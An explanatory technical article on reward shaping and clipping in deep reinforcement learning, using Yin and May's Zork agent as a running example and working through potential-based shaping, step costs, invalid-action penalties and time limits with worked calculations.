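# Reward shaping and reward clipping in deep reinforcement learning: step costs, invalid-action penalties and clipping to [-1, 1]

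## Rewards, deep Q-learning and a worked recipe from the game Zork

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to do this, so the agent can handle inputs as large as a screen of pixels or a page of text.

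In a game, the obvious reward is the change in score, but scoring moves can be rare, point values vary widely between games, and few games deduct points for wasted moves. People therefore edit the reward by hand. They subtract a little for every step (a step cost), subtract more when the environment refuses an action (an invalid-action penalty), and limit the result to a fixed range, usually -1 to 1 (reward clipping). The step cost and the penalty are examples of reward shaping, which means adding hand-designed terms to the reward to guide learning. Each edit takes about a line of code, but it can change the problem the agent is learning to solve in ways that are not always obvious.

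### States, actions and returns

At every step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. In a text game an action is a typed command such as "go north". The description of a room does not show what the player is carrying, so it is safer to define the state as everything the player has read and typed so far. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. An episode of play ends when the agent reaches a terminal state (the player dies or wins) or the experimenter's step limit.

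The agent is after more than the next reward. It tries to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward three steps away keeps 97% of its weight. Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015), in *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set $\gamma$ to 0.5 for their text-game agents, so the same reward keeps only 12.5%.

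The raw score is the environment's own reward or game score. The reward is the number the agent receives during training, after any edits to the raw score. Researchers normally train the agent on the reward and judge it by the raw score, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The Q-learning target

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. An agent with correct Q-values would need nothing else, since the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each action the agent compares its old estimate with a target:

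$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. If $s'$ is terminal there is no future to add, and the target is $r$ alone. The gap $y - Q(s,a)$ is the temporal-difference error, and learning consists of shrinking it.

With a handful of states the agent can keep its estimates in a table. Atari games and text games have far too many for that, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to estimate the Q-values, which gave them the deep Q-network, or DQN. They adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared loss

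$$\left(y - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

and trained the same design, with the same settings, on seven Atari games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three.

Every change to the reward enters this procedure through the $r$ in the target. A changed target changes the estimate for one state, and that estimate then appears inside the maximum for the states that lead to it. The size of $r$ matters as well as its sign, because the gradient of a squared loss is proportional to the error. While the network still predicts values near zero, a reward of 100 produces a gradient about 100 times as large as a reward of 1 does.

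A DQN agent stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it. This breaks up the strong correlation between neighbouring steps and lets the agent learn from each transition many times. To explore, the agent usually takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Mnih and colleagues began with $\varepsilon = 1$, so every action was random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames.

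Policy-gradient methods, the other large family of algorithms, adjust the policy itself. They make an action more probable when the return that followed was better than expected and less probable when it was worse. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classes them as direct policy optimization. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses these methods, and there an edited reward affects the policy through the return of a whole attempt or through estimates of that return.

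### Three rules for Zork

The running example here is a small recipe that Yin and May used to train a DQN to play Zork I in *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019). Zork is a text adventure that began at MIT in the late 1970s. The player explores a house, a forest and an underground empire by typing short commands, and earns up to 350 points, mainly for finding treasures and bringing them home. Yin and May took the log of an expert who wins all 350 points in 345 steps, and let their agent choose only among the 130 different commands in it. Each episode lasted at most 600 steps.

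They edited the reward with three rules:

1. Add -0.1 to every reward.
2. Add -1 when the game's reply contains a phrase such as "you don't ..." or "you can't ...".
3. Clip the result to the range from -1 to 1, leaving anything already inside that range alone.

As one formula, with $r$ for the points that the game has just awarded and $n$ equal to 1 after a negative reply and 0 otherwise:

$$r' = \max\left(-1, \min\left(1,\; r - 0.1 - n\right)\right)$$

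The second rule is called a negative-feedback penalty. It is an invalid-action penalty that depends on reading the game's reply, because the game has no separate signal for a refused command.

Earlier work had used both step penalties and reward clipping. Narasimhan and colleagues penalized their agent 0.01 per step, a tenth of Yin and May's figure, in a small game set in a house, where the best average total reward was about 0.98. Mnih and colleagues clipped Atari rewards but used a different rule, sign clipping, which replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with -1. In Zork, sign clipping would turn the -0.1 for an ordinary step into -1, so a harmless move would receive the same reward as a refused one.

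With these rules and several other improvements, the agent settled at a raw score of 40 within a million training steps, or about ten hours. Yin and May report that this matched the best result at the time. Language models have since gone much further without such training. In the April 2026 update of the blog test *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, GPT-5.4-pro got almost to the end of Zork I with the manual, a map and a guide. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 had finished a new ten-room adventure, as the game's designer recounts in *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*.

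### The egg quest, before and after

Yin and May illustrate the game with its shortest useful task. From the starting point in front of a white house, the player walks north twice, climbs a tree and takes a jewelled egg from a bird's nest. The player earns 5 points for the last of these four commands and nothing for the others.

The table shows the log with the game's own points and with the edited rewards. It also gives the Q-value of each command, assuming for simplicity that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that the episode ends when the player has the egg.

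| State (current location) | Action | Points from the game | Edited reward | Q-value with the game's points | Q-value with edited rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West of House | go north | 0 | -0.1 | 3.645 | 0.458 |
| North of House | go north | 0 | -0.1 | 4.05 | 0.62 |
| Forest Path | climb tree | 0 | -0.1 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Up a Tree | take the egg | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The Q-values are easiest to read from the bottom up. Taking the egg ends the episode, so its Q-value equals its reward, which is 5 in the original game. After the edits the reward is 1, because 5 - 0.1 = 4.9 is clipped to 1. This assumes that clipping happens after the subtraction; the reverse order would give 0.9. Climbing the tree then has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with the original points and -0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 with the edited ones. The Q-values of the earlier steps, back to the house, are calculated the same way.

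The agent learns the quest backward from the reward. If the game's own points are the only rewards, every reward in the training data for this quest is zero until the agent happens to take the egg, so the data give no basis for preferring one command to another. After the first success, the value of "take the egg" begins to rise, then the value of climbing the tree, and eventually the value of setting off north.

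Suppose that the agent, standing in front of the house, types a command that the game refuses with "you can't". The command earns 0 points, which the edits lower to -1.1 and the clip raises to -1. If the player can still fetch the egg afterwards, the refused command has a Q-value of 0.9 × 3.645 ≈ 3.28 under the original points, lower than the 3.645 for going north only because of the delay. Under the edited rewards, the refused command has a Q-value of -1 + 0.9 × 0.458 ≈ -0.59, against 0.458 for going north. The gap between the two commands has grown from about 0.36 to about 1.05, even though the reward for the egg has shrunk to a fifth of its original size. The agent can also learn from a single step that the refused command is bad, without first finding the egg.

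### Why the agent saw so few rewards

That last point matters because an agent is so unlikely to succeed in Zork by chance. For the egg quest alone, Yin and May limited the choice to 11 commands. An agent that picks among them at random follows the four-step path straight away about once in 14,641 attempts ($11^4$). With all 130 commands, the figure is about one in 286 million. The odds per episode are better, since the agent has many steps in which to find the tree, but random play soon becomes very unlikely to complete a quest as the chain of necessary commands gets longer. Yin and May's second quest, which ends with killing a troll, takes 13 commands from a choice of 21.

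In an experiment with 11 actions, they stored 43,069 transitions, of which 98.7% had zero or negative reward. With 21 actions, they stored 58,608, and the share was 99.9%, which leaves roughly 59 transitions with a positive reward. The agent trains on batches of 32, and if it draws them uniformly from the transitions stored in the 21-action experiment, only about one batch in thirty will contain a positive reward.

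There are two ways to respond to this. One is to show the network the rare successes more often. Narasimhan and colleagues drew a quarter of every batch from transitions with positive reward, and Yin and May tried two weighted sampling schemes of their own. The other is to make the ordinary transitions more informative with hand-made rewards. The -1 for a refused command does this directly. The -0.1 is the same for every action, so it doesn't help the agent choose between commands in a single step. It can only affect learning by adding up over paths of different lengths.

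### The stated reasons

Yin and May write that reward shaping "can embed common sense into the training process" and so lead to better agents. They add the -0.1 "for the sake of faster convergence", but don't explain how a constant penalty would speed up training. Narasimhan and colleagues used theirs to push the agent towards solutions with fewer steps, which is a different goal from faster training. Yin and May justify the -1 by observing that a reply such as "you can't" means something was wrong with the command. They say clipping reduces the harm done by unusually large rewards and makes the agent independent of each game's scoring system, which should help it generalize to other games.

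Their account of sampling gives the most concrete reason for clipping. One of their schemes draws each transition with a weight of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. An egg worth 5 would get a weight of about 148, compared with 1 for a transition with zero reward, and a more valuable treasure would crowd out nearly all other transitions. Clipping the egg's reward to 1 reduces its weight to about 2.7. This argument is sound for that scheme but does little to justify clipping in an ordinary DQN.

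The rest is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Yin and May compare ways of encoding the text, ways of sampling from the replay memory, and the effect of reordering the words of each sentence by grammar. The only reward change they test is an additional penalty for repeated failures. They never remove the step cost, the negative-feedback penalty or the clip, although they write that they "find" clipping to be important. They also train only on Zork I (the egg and troll quests are parts of it), so no experiment supports the claim about other games.

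The score of 40 is also weak evidence for the three reward rules, since Yin and May give no score for the same agent without them. If anything, the paper's comparison suggests that other changes mattered more. The rules appear in the general set-up, so they presumably applied to the plainest version of the agent too, and that version never got beyond the egg in two million training steps. The agent got further with a sampling scheme that favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors, followed by an encoder that keeps track of word positions.

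## Testing whether a reward change alters the best policy

In the egg quest, Yin and May's edits to the reward changed every Q-value but not the best command in any state. Other edits do change the best command, and more training then only brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour. The first check is therefore whether the policy with the highest return under the edited reward also has the highest return under the raw score. For a step cost or an invalid-action penalty, this check takes a few lines of algebra and no training.

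### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

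Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four states leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every forward move to encourage progress. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives -1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 per round trip. If it does this for long enough, it collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 from every backward move fixes this, because a round trip then totals -2, as it did under the original reward.

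### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of repair into a general rule. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Their theorem is that adding the extra term does not change which policies are best. The designer can choose $\Phi$ freely, for example as a guess at how close a state is to the goal. The online notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

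To see why it works, take an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up the discounted shaping terms:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\right) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states cancels, because it is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same power of $\gamma$ each time. If the episode never ends, $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If it ends, the designer has to set the terminal state's potential to zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so the return of every policy from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

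The same sum works from any later state, so shaping lowers each Q-value by the potential of its state. Klassen points out that a policy slightly worse than the best one is therefore worse by the same amount after shaping, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

Potential-based shaping can change the best policy if terminal states have nonzero potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1 the agent learns to prefer the terminal state with no reward. Setting both terminal potentials to zero fixes this.

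Li, Devidze and Fellenz (2023), in *Learning to Play Text-based Adventure Games with Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have missed this. They use the agent's own running estimate of each state's value as the potential. Their printed formula drops the future value when the game ends but keeps the potential of the last state, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. Their agent still learned faster with shaping on some games.

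Ng and colleagues also show that any added reward that is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily the one at hand. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the best policy, because it multiplies every return by that number. Any other change to the rewards may still preserve the best policy in Zork, but showing this requires some knowledge of the game.

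Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the exact condition for a single environment. An edited reward $R'$ keeps the same set of best policies if and only if one can give each state a number $\Psi(s)$ such that, for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

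with equality for the actions that were best under the old reward and for no others. Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states, and $\Psi(s)$ turns out to be the value of $s$ under the new reward.

A penalty that only lowers the reward for actions that were never the best choice leaves the best policy unchanged. The old values still work as $\Psi$, because the best actions reach equality as before and the others fall further short. But if a new version of the game makes one of those actions useful, the same penalty can change the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping preserves it whatever the rules of the game.

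### A constant cost per step

Suppose the designer subtracts $c$ from every reward. If episodes never end, every policy loses

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

and the ranking stands. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, every return drops by 10. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, conclude from this kind of sum that adding a constant to the reward never affects the best policy. But that leaves out endings, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A constant shift is the same as shaping with a constant potential, except on the step into a terminal state, where the potential has to fall to zero.

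How much difference does the exception make? The answer is a short derivation. Set the potential to $c/(1-\gamma)$ in every ordinary state and to 0 in every terminal state, and compare the resulting shaping with the step cost:

| Step | Potential-based shaping adds | Step cost adds | Step cost minus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into an ordinary state | $-c$ | $-c$ | $0$ |
| Into a terminal state | $-\dfrac{c}{1-\gamma}$ | $-c$ | $\dfrac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$ |

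So a step cost of $c$ equals potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy, plus a bonus of $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ for ending the episode by any route. The bonus is the discounted sum of the later step costs that the agent avoids. For $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 9.9.

That is nearly ten times the largest reward that Yin and May's clip allows, but their own bonus depends on their discount factor and would be only 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Narasimhan and colleagues used a cost of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.5$, which gave a bonus of 0.01.

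A step cost can change the best policy in an environment where each episode ends at either a treasure worth 1, twelve steps away, or a pit worth 0, one step away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no step cost, the return is about 0.90 for reaching the treasure and 0 for jumping into the pit. With a step cost of 0.1, the returns are about -0.24 and -0.1, so an agent that ends its episodes early by jumping into the pit is following the best policy for that reward.

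The bonus does no harm in a task that can end only in success and has nothing to collect on the way. Müller and Kudenko use such a task, a grid world where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. Giving a reward of -1 per step leads to the same best policy as giving a reward of 1 at the goal, because both favour the shortest path.

### Time limits and true endings

Yin and May stopped every episode after 600 steps, although the game would have continued. An agent collects the bonus at such a cutoff only if the code treats the cutoff as a terminal state. The learning target is then the last reward alone, so reaching the place where time ran out appears to spare the agent all future negative rewards. Keeping the estimated future value in the target removes the bonus.

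Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, say the choice should depend on what the limit is for. If the experimenter imposes it only to restart the agent often and give it varied experience, the target at the cutoff should include the future value, as at any other step. If the limit is part of the task, as in a football match, the agent should receive the remaining time as input, and running out of time counts as a true ending. Without that input, the agent gets conflicting targets for what looks like the same state and learns some average of them.

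They tested both remedies on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. When training included the estimated future value at the cutoff, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 time steps learned to hop for at least a million. When its input included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little more distance, which is useful only if the task really ends at the time limit.

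Their advice is compatible with Grześ's rule if the code treats the potential and the future value the same way at a cutoff. Grześ says that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops, including at time limits. Shaping subtracts a state's potential from its future value, and the $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ in the shaping term adds it back. Code that drops the future value at a cutoff should therefore set the potential to zero there, while code that keeps the future value should also keep the potential.

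Even so, a zero potential at a cutoff can mislead an agent that can't observe how much time is left. In some of Müller and Kudenko's grid-world experiments, the other states had large negative potentials, so running out of time brought a large positive reward. Some training runs converged very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a spot where an earlier episode had run out of time.

### When a penalty for refused actions is harmless

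An invalid-action penalty is not potential-based. To subtract 1 when an invalid command leaves the state unchanged, $\Phi$ would have to be $1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state where a command can be invalid. But that potential would also subtract 1 from every valid move between those states, which the penalty doesn't do. The general theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the designer has to check whether the penalty changes the best policy in the particular game.

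By the condition from Skalse and colleagues, the penalty is safe if a refused command is never the best choice. If the refusal changes nothing in the game and the player learns nothing useful from it, the player is in the same position one step later. The refused command is then worth $\gamma V$ before any penalty, where $V$ is the value of that position. This is why the refused command in front of the white house had a Q-value of 0.9 × 3.645. If points remain to be won and waiting has no advantage of its own, $\gamma V$ is less than $V$, so some other command is better. If there is nothing left to win, or no discounting, the refused command may tie with the best one, and the penalty then breaks the tie without losing any points.

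So a penalty of any size leaves the best policy unchanged if a refused action changes nothing and reveals nothing, and if waiting is never useful. The made-up examples below show that all three conditions matter. In each example, $\gamma$ is 0.9, the penalty is 1, and every episode ends when the player collects a prize, opens a box or leaves.

- **The refusal changes something.** A door is stuck. The first attempt to open it brings the reply "you can't", but it loosens the hinges, and the second attempt opens the door to a treasure worth 1. The player could instead pick up a coin worth 0.5.
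- **The refusal reveals something.** One of two boxes holds a treasure worth 1 and the other is empty. The player may open only one, so a blind guess is worth 0.5 on average. The game never lets the player lift the red box, but it answers "you can't, it's too heavy" if the treasure is inside and "you can't, it's nailed down" if not.
- **Waiting is useful.** The player has a treasure that pays 1 on leaving the building. A guard at the exit will take half of it now, but will be gone next turn. There is no "wait" command, so the only way to let a turn pass is to type something that the game refuses.

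The arithmetic is the same in each case. With the raw score, the refused command is the first step of a plan worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which beats the alternative at 0.5. With the penalty, the plan is worth -1 + 0.9 = -0.1, so the alternative is better. The guard example would no longer work if the game had a free "wait" command, since the agent could use that instead.

In text games, the condition about information is probably the one to worry about. A reply such as "you can't open it, it's locked" is also a hint to look for a key. The reply becomes part of the player's state, even though the rest of the game hasn't changed.

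### Shaping as a change of starting estimates

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so it can only affect the agent during learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that in Q-learning with a table, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. He compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards and starts from some table $Q_0(s,a)$ with one that receives only the original rewards but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout.

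The proof is by induction. Suppose that the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far. If $Q_1$ is the first learner's current table, the second learner's entries are then still $Q_1(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, and its temporal-difference error is

$$r + \gamma\left(\Phi(s') + \max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right) - \left(Q_1(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(s')$ is outside the maximum because it is the same for every action. The two potentials contribute $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is the shaping reward that the first learner receives. The two errors are therefore equal, so the next update is the same too.

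The two learners also behave alike. Within any state, their Q-values differ by the same $\Phi(s)$ for every action, so the gaps between actions are the same for both learners. Most common ways of choosing an action, including DQN's, depend only on those gaps. When Q-values are stored in a table, a designer could therefore skip the shaping rewards and set better initial values instead.

It follows that, in a task without endings, a constant step cost of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ has the same effect as starting every Q-value 10 higher. The Q-values of actions the agent has tried fall towards their true values, while those of untried actions stay high, so the agent goes on to try them. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in deterministic environments, the time a learner with optimistic initial Q-values needs to find a goal for the first time grows only polynomially with the number of states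 and actions, while a pessimistic learner may need exponential time. This could be the reason missing from Yin and May's remark about faster convergence.

Part of the result carries over to neural networks. Adding a fixed function $\Phi(s)$ to a network's output produces the same errors as shaping, by the same algebra, and the same gradients, because $\Phi$ has no trainable weights. For a constant potential, this is the same as starting a linear output layer with a higher bias. Sun and colleagues build on this equivalence, treating a negative shift as a way to encourage exploration and a positive one as a way to make the agent cautious about actions missing from its data.

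The optimism itself is less dependable in a network than in a table, where the entry for an untried action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. Every update to a network also changes the estimates for other states, including ones the agent has never seen, so the high starting values can fade before they prompt any exploration. Müller and Kudenko cite this drift as the reason they did not tune the potential to the network's initial Q-values in their DQN experiments.

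### The same optimum can be harder to reach

The theorem concerns the best policy, and a finite training run may end far from it. For example, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports that agents stopped exploring under a small penalty that left the best policy unchanged.

Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive training can be to the initial Q-values, even with an ideal potential, the true optimal value of every state. In a 25-by-25 grid world, this potential makes the shaped reward exactly zero for every best move and negative for every other move, so the agent hardly has to plan. A Q-learner whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, but learners that started at 1 or -1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes the agent try everything, possibly several times. With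 an overly pessimistic start at -1, a mediocre move can look better than the untried ones after a single attempt, and the agent keeps repeating it.

They then trained DQNs on two standard control tasks, each time adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In theory, these constants don't change the best policy. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step, constants that raised the reward per step left performance close to zero, while shaped agents with no shift or a negative one learned faster than an unshaped agent. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and receives -1 per step, only two settings solved the task reliably. The better one added 1 to the reward of every ordinary step, which exactly cancelled the step cost.

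## Setting a cost per step

Müller and Kudenko's agents did best in Mountain Car when a constant shift cancelled the step cost, whereas Yin and May added a step cost to speed up training. These choices need not conflict, because Müller and Kudenko's agents also received a shaping reward, which gave them feedback before they reached the goal. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches the goal has no such feedback, and a step cost can make its random search systematic.

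### How a step cost organises the search

A made-up game has 20 rooms in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each room has two unmarked exits, one to the next room and one back to the first.

Suppose that the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and that every Q-value starts at zero. As in the egg quest, the Q-values stay at zero until the agent's first success, so it chooses between its two moves at random. It needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average. Koenig (1997) points out in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that replaying old transitions before the first success doesn't help, because it leaves the Q-values at zero.

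If the reward function subtracts 1 for every move, the Q-value of a wrong exit from a room drops below zero the first time the agent takes it. The right exit, still untried, stays at zero, so the agent takes it on the next visit. The values of explored rooms keep falling as the agent passes through them, which drives it towards exits it has not tried.

Koenig and Simmons (1993) analysed this effect in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* for tabular Q-learning in deterministic environments. With a goal reward alone, the number of steps before the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a cost per action, on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions in each. For the 20 rooms, this is 800 steps, up to a constant factor.

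No learner that starts without knowledge of the environment can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a layout of $n$ states in which any such learner may need at least $(n^3 - n)/6$ steps, or 1,330 for $n = 20$. The growth is cubic because the number of actions per state increases with $n$ in this layout. In some other layouts, a learner that also builds a map is much faster.

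The step cost matters because it makes zero an optimistic starting Q-value. Koenig shows that a learner with a goal reward and no step cost has the same guarantee if its Q-values start at 1.

The guarantee covers only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and it assumes that the outcome of an action never varies. When outcomes are random, a few unlucky results can push the estimated value of a good action below its true value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value may then never try the good one again, so it still needs some random exploration.

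### A wider lead for the best action

After the agent first finds the goal, it must still learn to tell the best action from one that is slightly worse. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) studies this through the action gap, the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. When the gap is small, a small error in the estimates can reverse the order of the two actions.

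Their test was a row of 60 states with the start at the left end, the goal at the right end, and $\gamma = 0.95$. These are the gaps for three ways of rewarding the agent:

| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, nothing elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| -1 per step, nothing at the goal | 0.0485 |
| 1 at the goal and -1 per step | 0.0509 |

The Q-learner learned faster with either of the last two rewards than with the goal reward alone.

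The gap is smallest at the start, 59 moves from the goal, where a wrong move leaves the agent in place and wastes one step. With the goal reward, the wasted step multiplies the discounted reward by another $\gamma$, so the loss is $\gamma^{59}(1-\gamma) \approx 0.0024$. With the step cost, the agent receives one extra penalty at the end of its path, which lowers the return from the start by $\gamma^{59} \approx 0.0485$. The third gap is the sum of the other two.

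The step cost contributes $1/(1-\gamma) = 20$ times as much to the gap as the goal reward does, but only because the two are the same size. Its contribution is proportional to its size. With a goal reward of 1, adding a cost of 0.1 per step would triple the gap to 0.0073, while adding a cost of 0.01 would widen it by only a fifth.

A second test used a small grid with a goal and a lava square, where moves sometimes slip sideways. The usual rewards for this grid are -0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and -1 for the lava. Sowerby and colleagues' reward-design algorithm set them to -0.0223, 0.6119 and -1 instead. The Q-learner then ranked the right action first in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, up from 83,666. The step cost is about 4% of the goal reward in both versions, so the gain probably comes more from the lava penalty, which became larger relative to the goal reward.

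### Evidence from neural networks

An experiment by Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) suggests that a step cost can also ease exploration for a DQN. They used a version of Mountain Car with a longer valley, in which the car easily strays far from the goal. They trained some agents with a reward of 1 at the goal and others with -1 per step, and tuned the training settings separately for each reward. They also varied how often they randomly returned the car to its starting point.

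With the goal reward, moderate resetting sped up learning because the agents reached the goal more often. With a reward of -1 per step, resetting made little difference, and the highest rates were slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration was no longer the main bottleneck, since the agent received a signal on every transition. They ran each setting 2,048 times, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is still indirect, because the experiment compared reset rates and used different learning rates and exploration schedules for the two rewards. In the ordinary valley, where the agents found the goal without help, resetting did not help under either reward.

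Sun and colleagues treat shifting rewards downward as a way to encourage exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports a test of this on an agent that adjusts a genetic algorithm's settings while it runs. The agent explored too little with the original reward. Subtracting 3 from every reward helped at a problem size of 100, but at size 300 the performance measure fell by half. The comparison also uses the best shift found for each size, which biases it in the method's favor. A downward shift seems worth trying when an agent explores too little, but the size of the shift needs tuning for each problem.

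### Choosing the size

A larger step cost is better for exploration and for the action gap, but the ending bonus from the previous section limits how large it can be. If the agent can end the episode without succeeding, a large cost gives it an incentive to do so. The following procedure finds the limit for a task with one goal reward $G$.

1. Estimate $N$, the number of steps in a good episode, from an expert's log or a scripted solution.
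2. Compare the total cost of those steps with the goal reward. The return for finishing is $\gamma^{N-1}G - c\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$.
3. Work out the return for wandering until the time limit of $T$ steps, which is $-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$ if the limit counts as an ending.
4. Find the cheapest way to end the episode without succeeding, such as walking into a pit. If it takes $K$ steps and has no penalty of its own, its return is $-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma}$.

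Finishing has to beat quitting by a clear margin. Without discounting, this means that $c$ must be below $G/(N-K)$.

As an example, let the goal be worth 1 and take 50 steps to reach, with a pit 5 steps away, a time limit of 200 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$. The returns for three possible costs are:

| Cost per step | Finish | Jump into the pit | Wander until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -3.34 | -0.49 | -8.66 |
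| 0.01 | 0.22 | -0.05 | -0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.41 | -0.02 | -0.43 |

With a cost of 0.1 per step, the best policy is to jump into the pit. Finishing becomes the best policy when the cost is below about 0.018. Both smaller costs leave some margin for an agent that takes more than 50 steps.

The last column matters early in training. An agent that has never reached the goal can only compare the pit with wandering, and the pit is better at any positive cost. It may settle on jumping into the pit before it finds the goal. Lowering the cost won't reverse that order, but a penalty for failing will. If the step into the pit gives a total reward of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, ending the episode there is no better than wandering forever. For a cost of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that total is -1.

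Clipping rewards to [-1, 1] limits any penalty to 1, so a penalty can cancel the whole benefit of quitting only if the step cost $c$ is at most $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, Yin and May's step cost of 0.1 would need a penalty of 10.

### Rules of thumb

A common shortcut for setting the step cost is to divide the goal reward by the maximum number of steps in an episode. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control*, Souza and Velho (2020) trained a virtual dog to collect objects, with a reward of 1 for reaching the object. They subtracted 0.0005 per step, chosen to be close to 1 divided by the number of steps, so that the accumulated cost would not outweigh the other rewards. Leaving the training area ended the episode with a reward of -1, so the dog could not escape the step cost without a large penalty.

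Without discounting, this rule makes finishing within the step limit $T$ better than quitting. An agent that finishes in $N < T$ steps gets $G(1 - N/T)$, which is positive, while one that quits without a reward gets less than zero. With discounting, the rule can fail when the goal is far away. For example, with a cost of 0.0005, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a goal 500 steps away, finishing returns about -0.04, which is worse than the roughly -0.002 from quitting after five steps.

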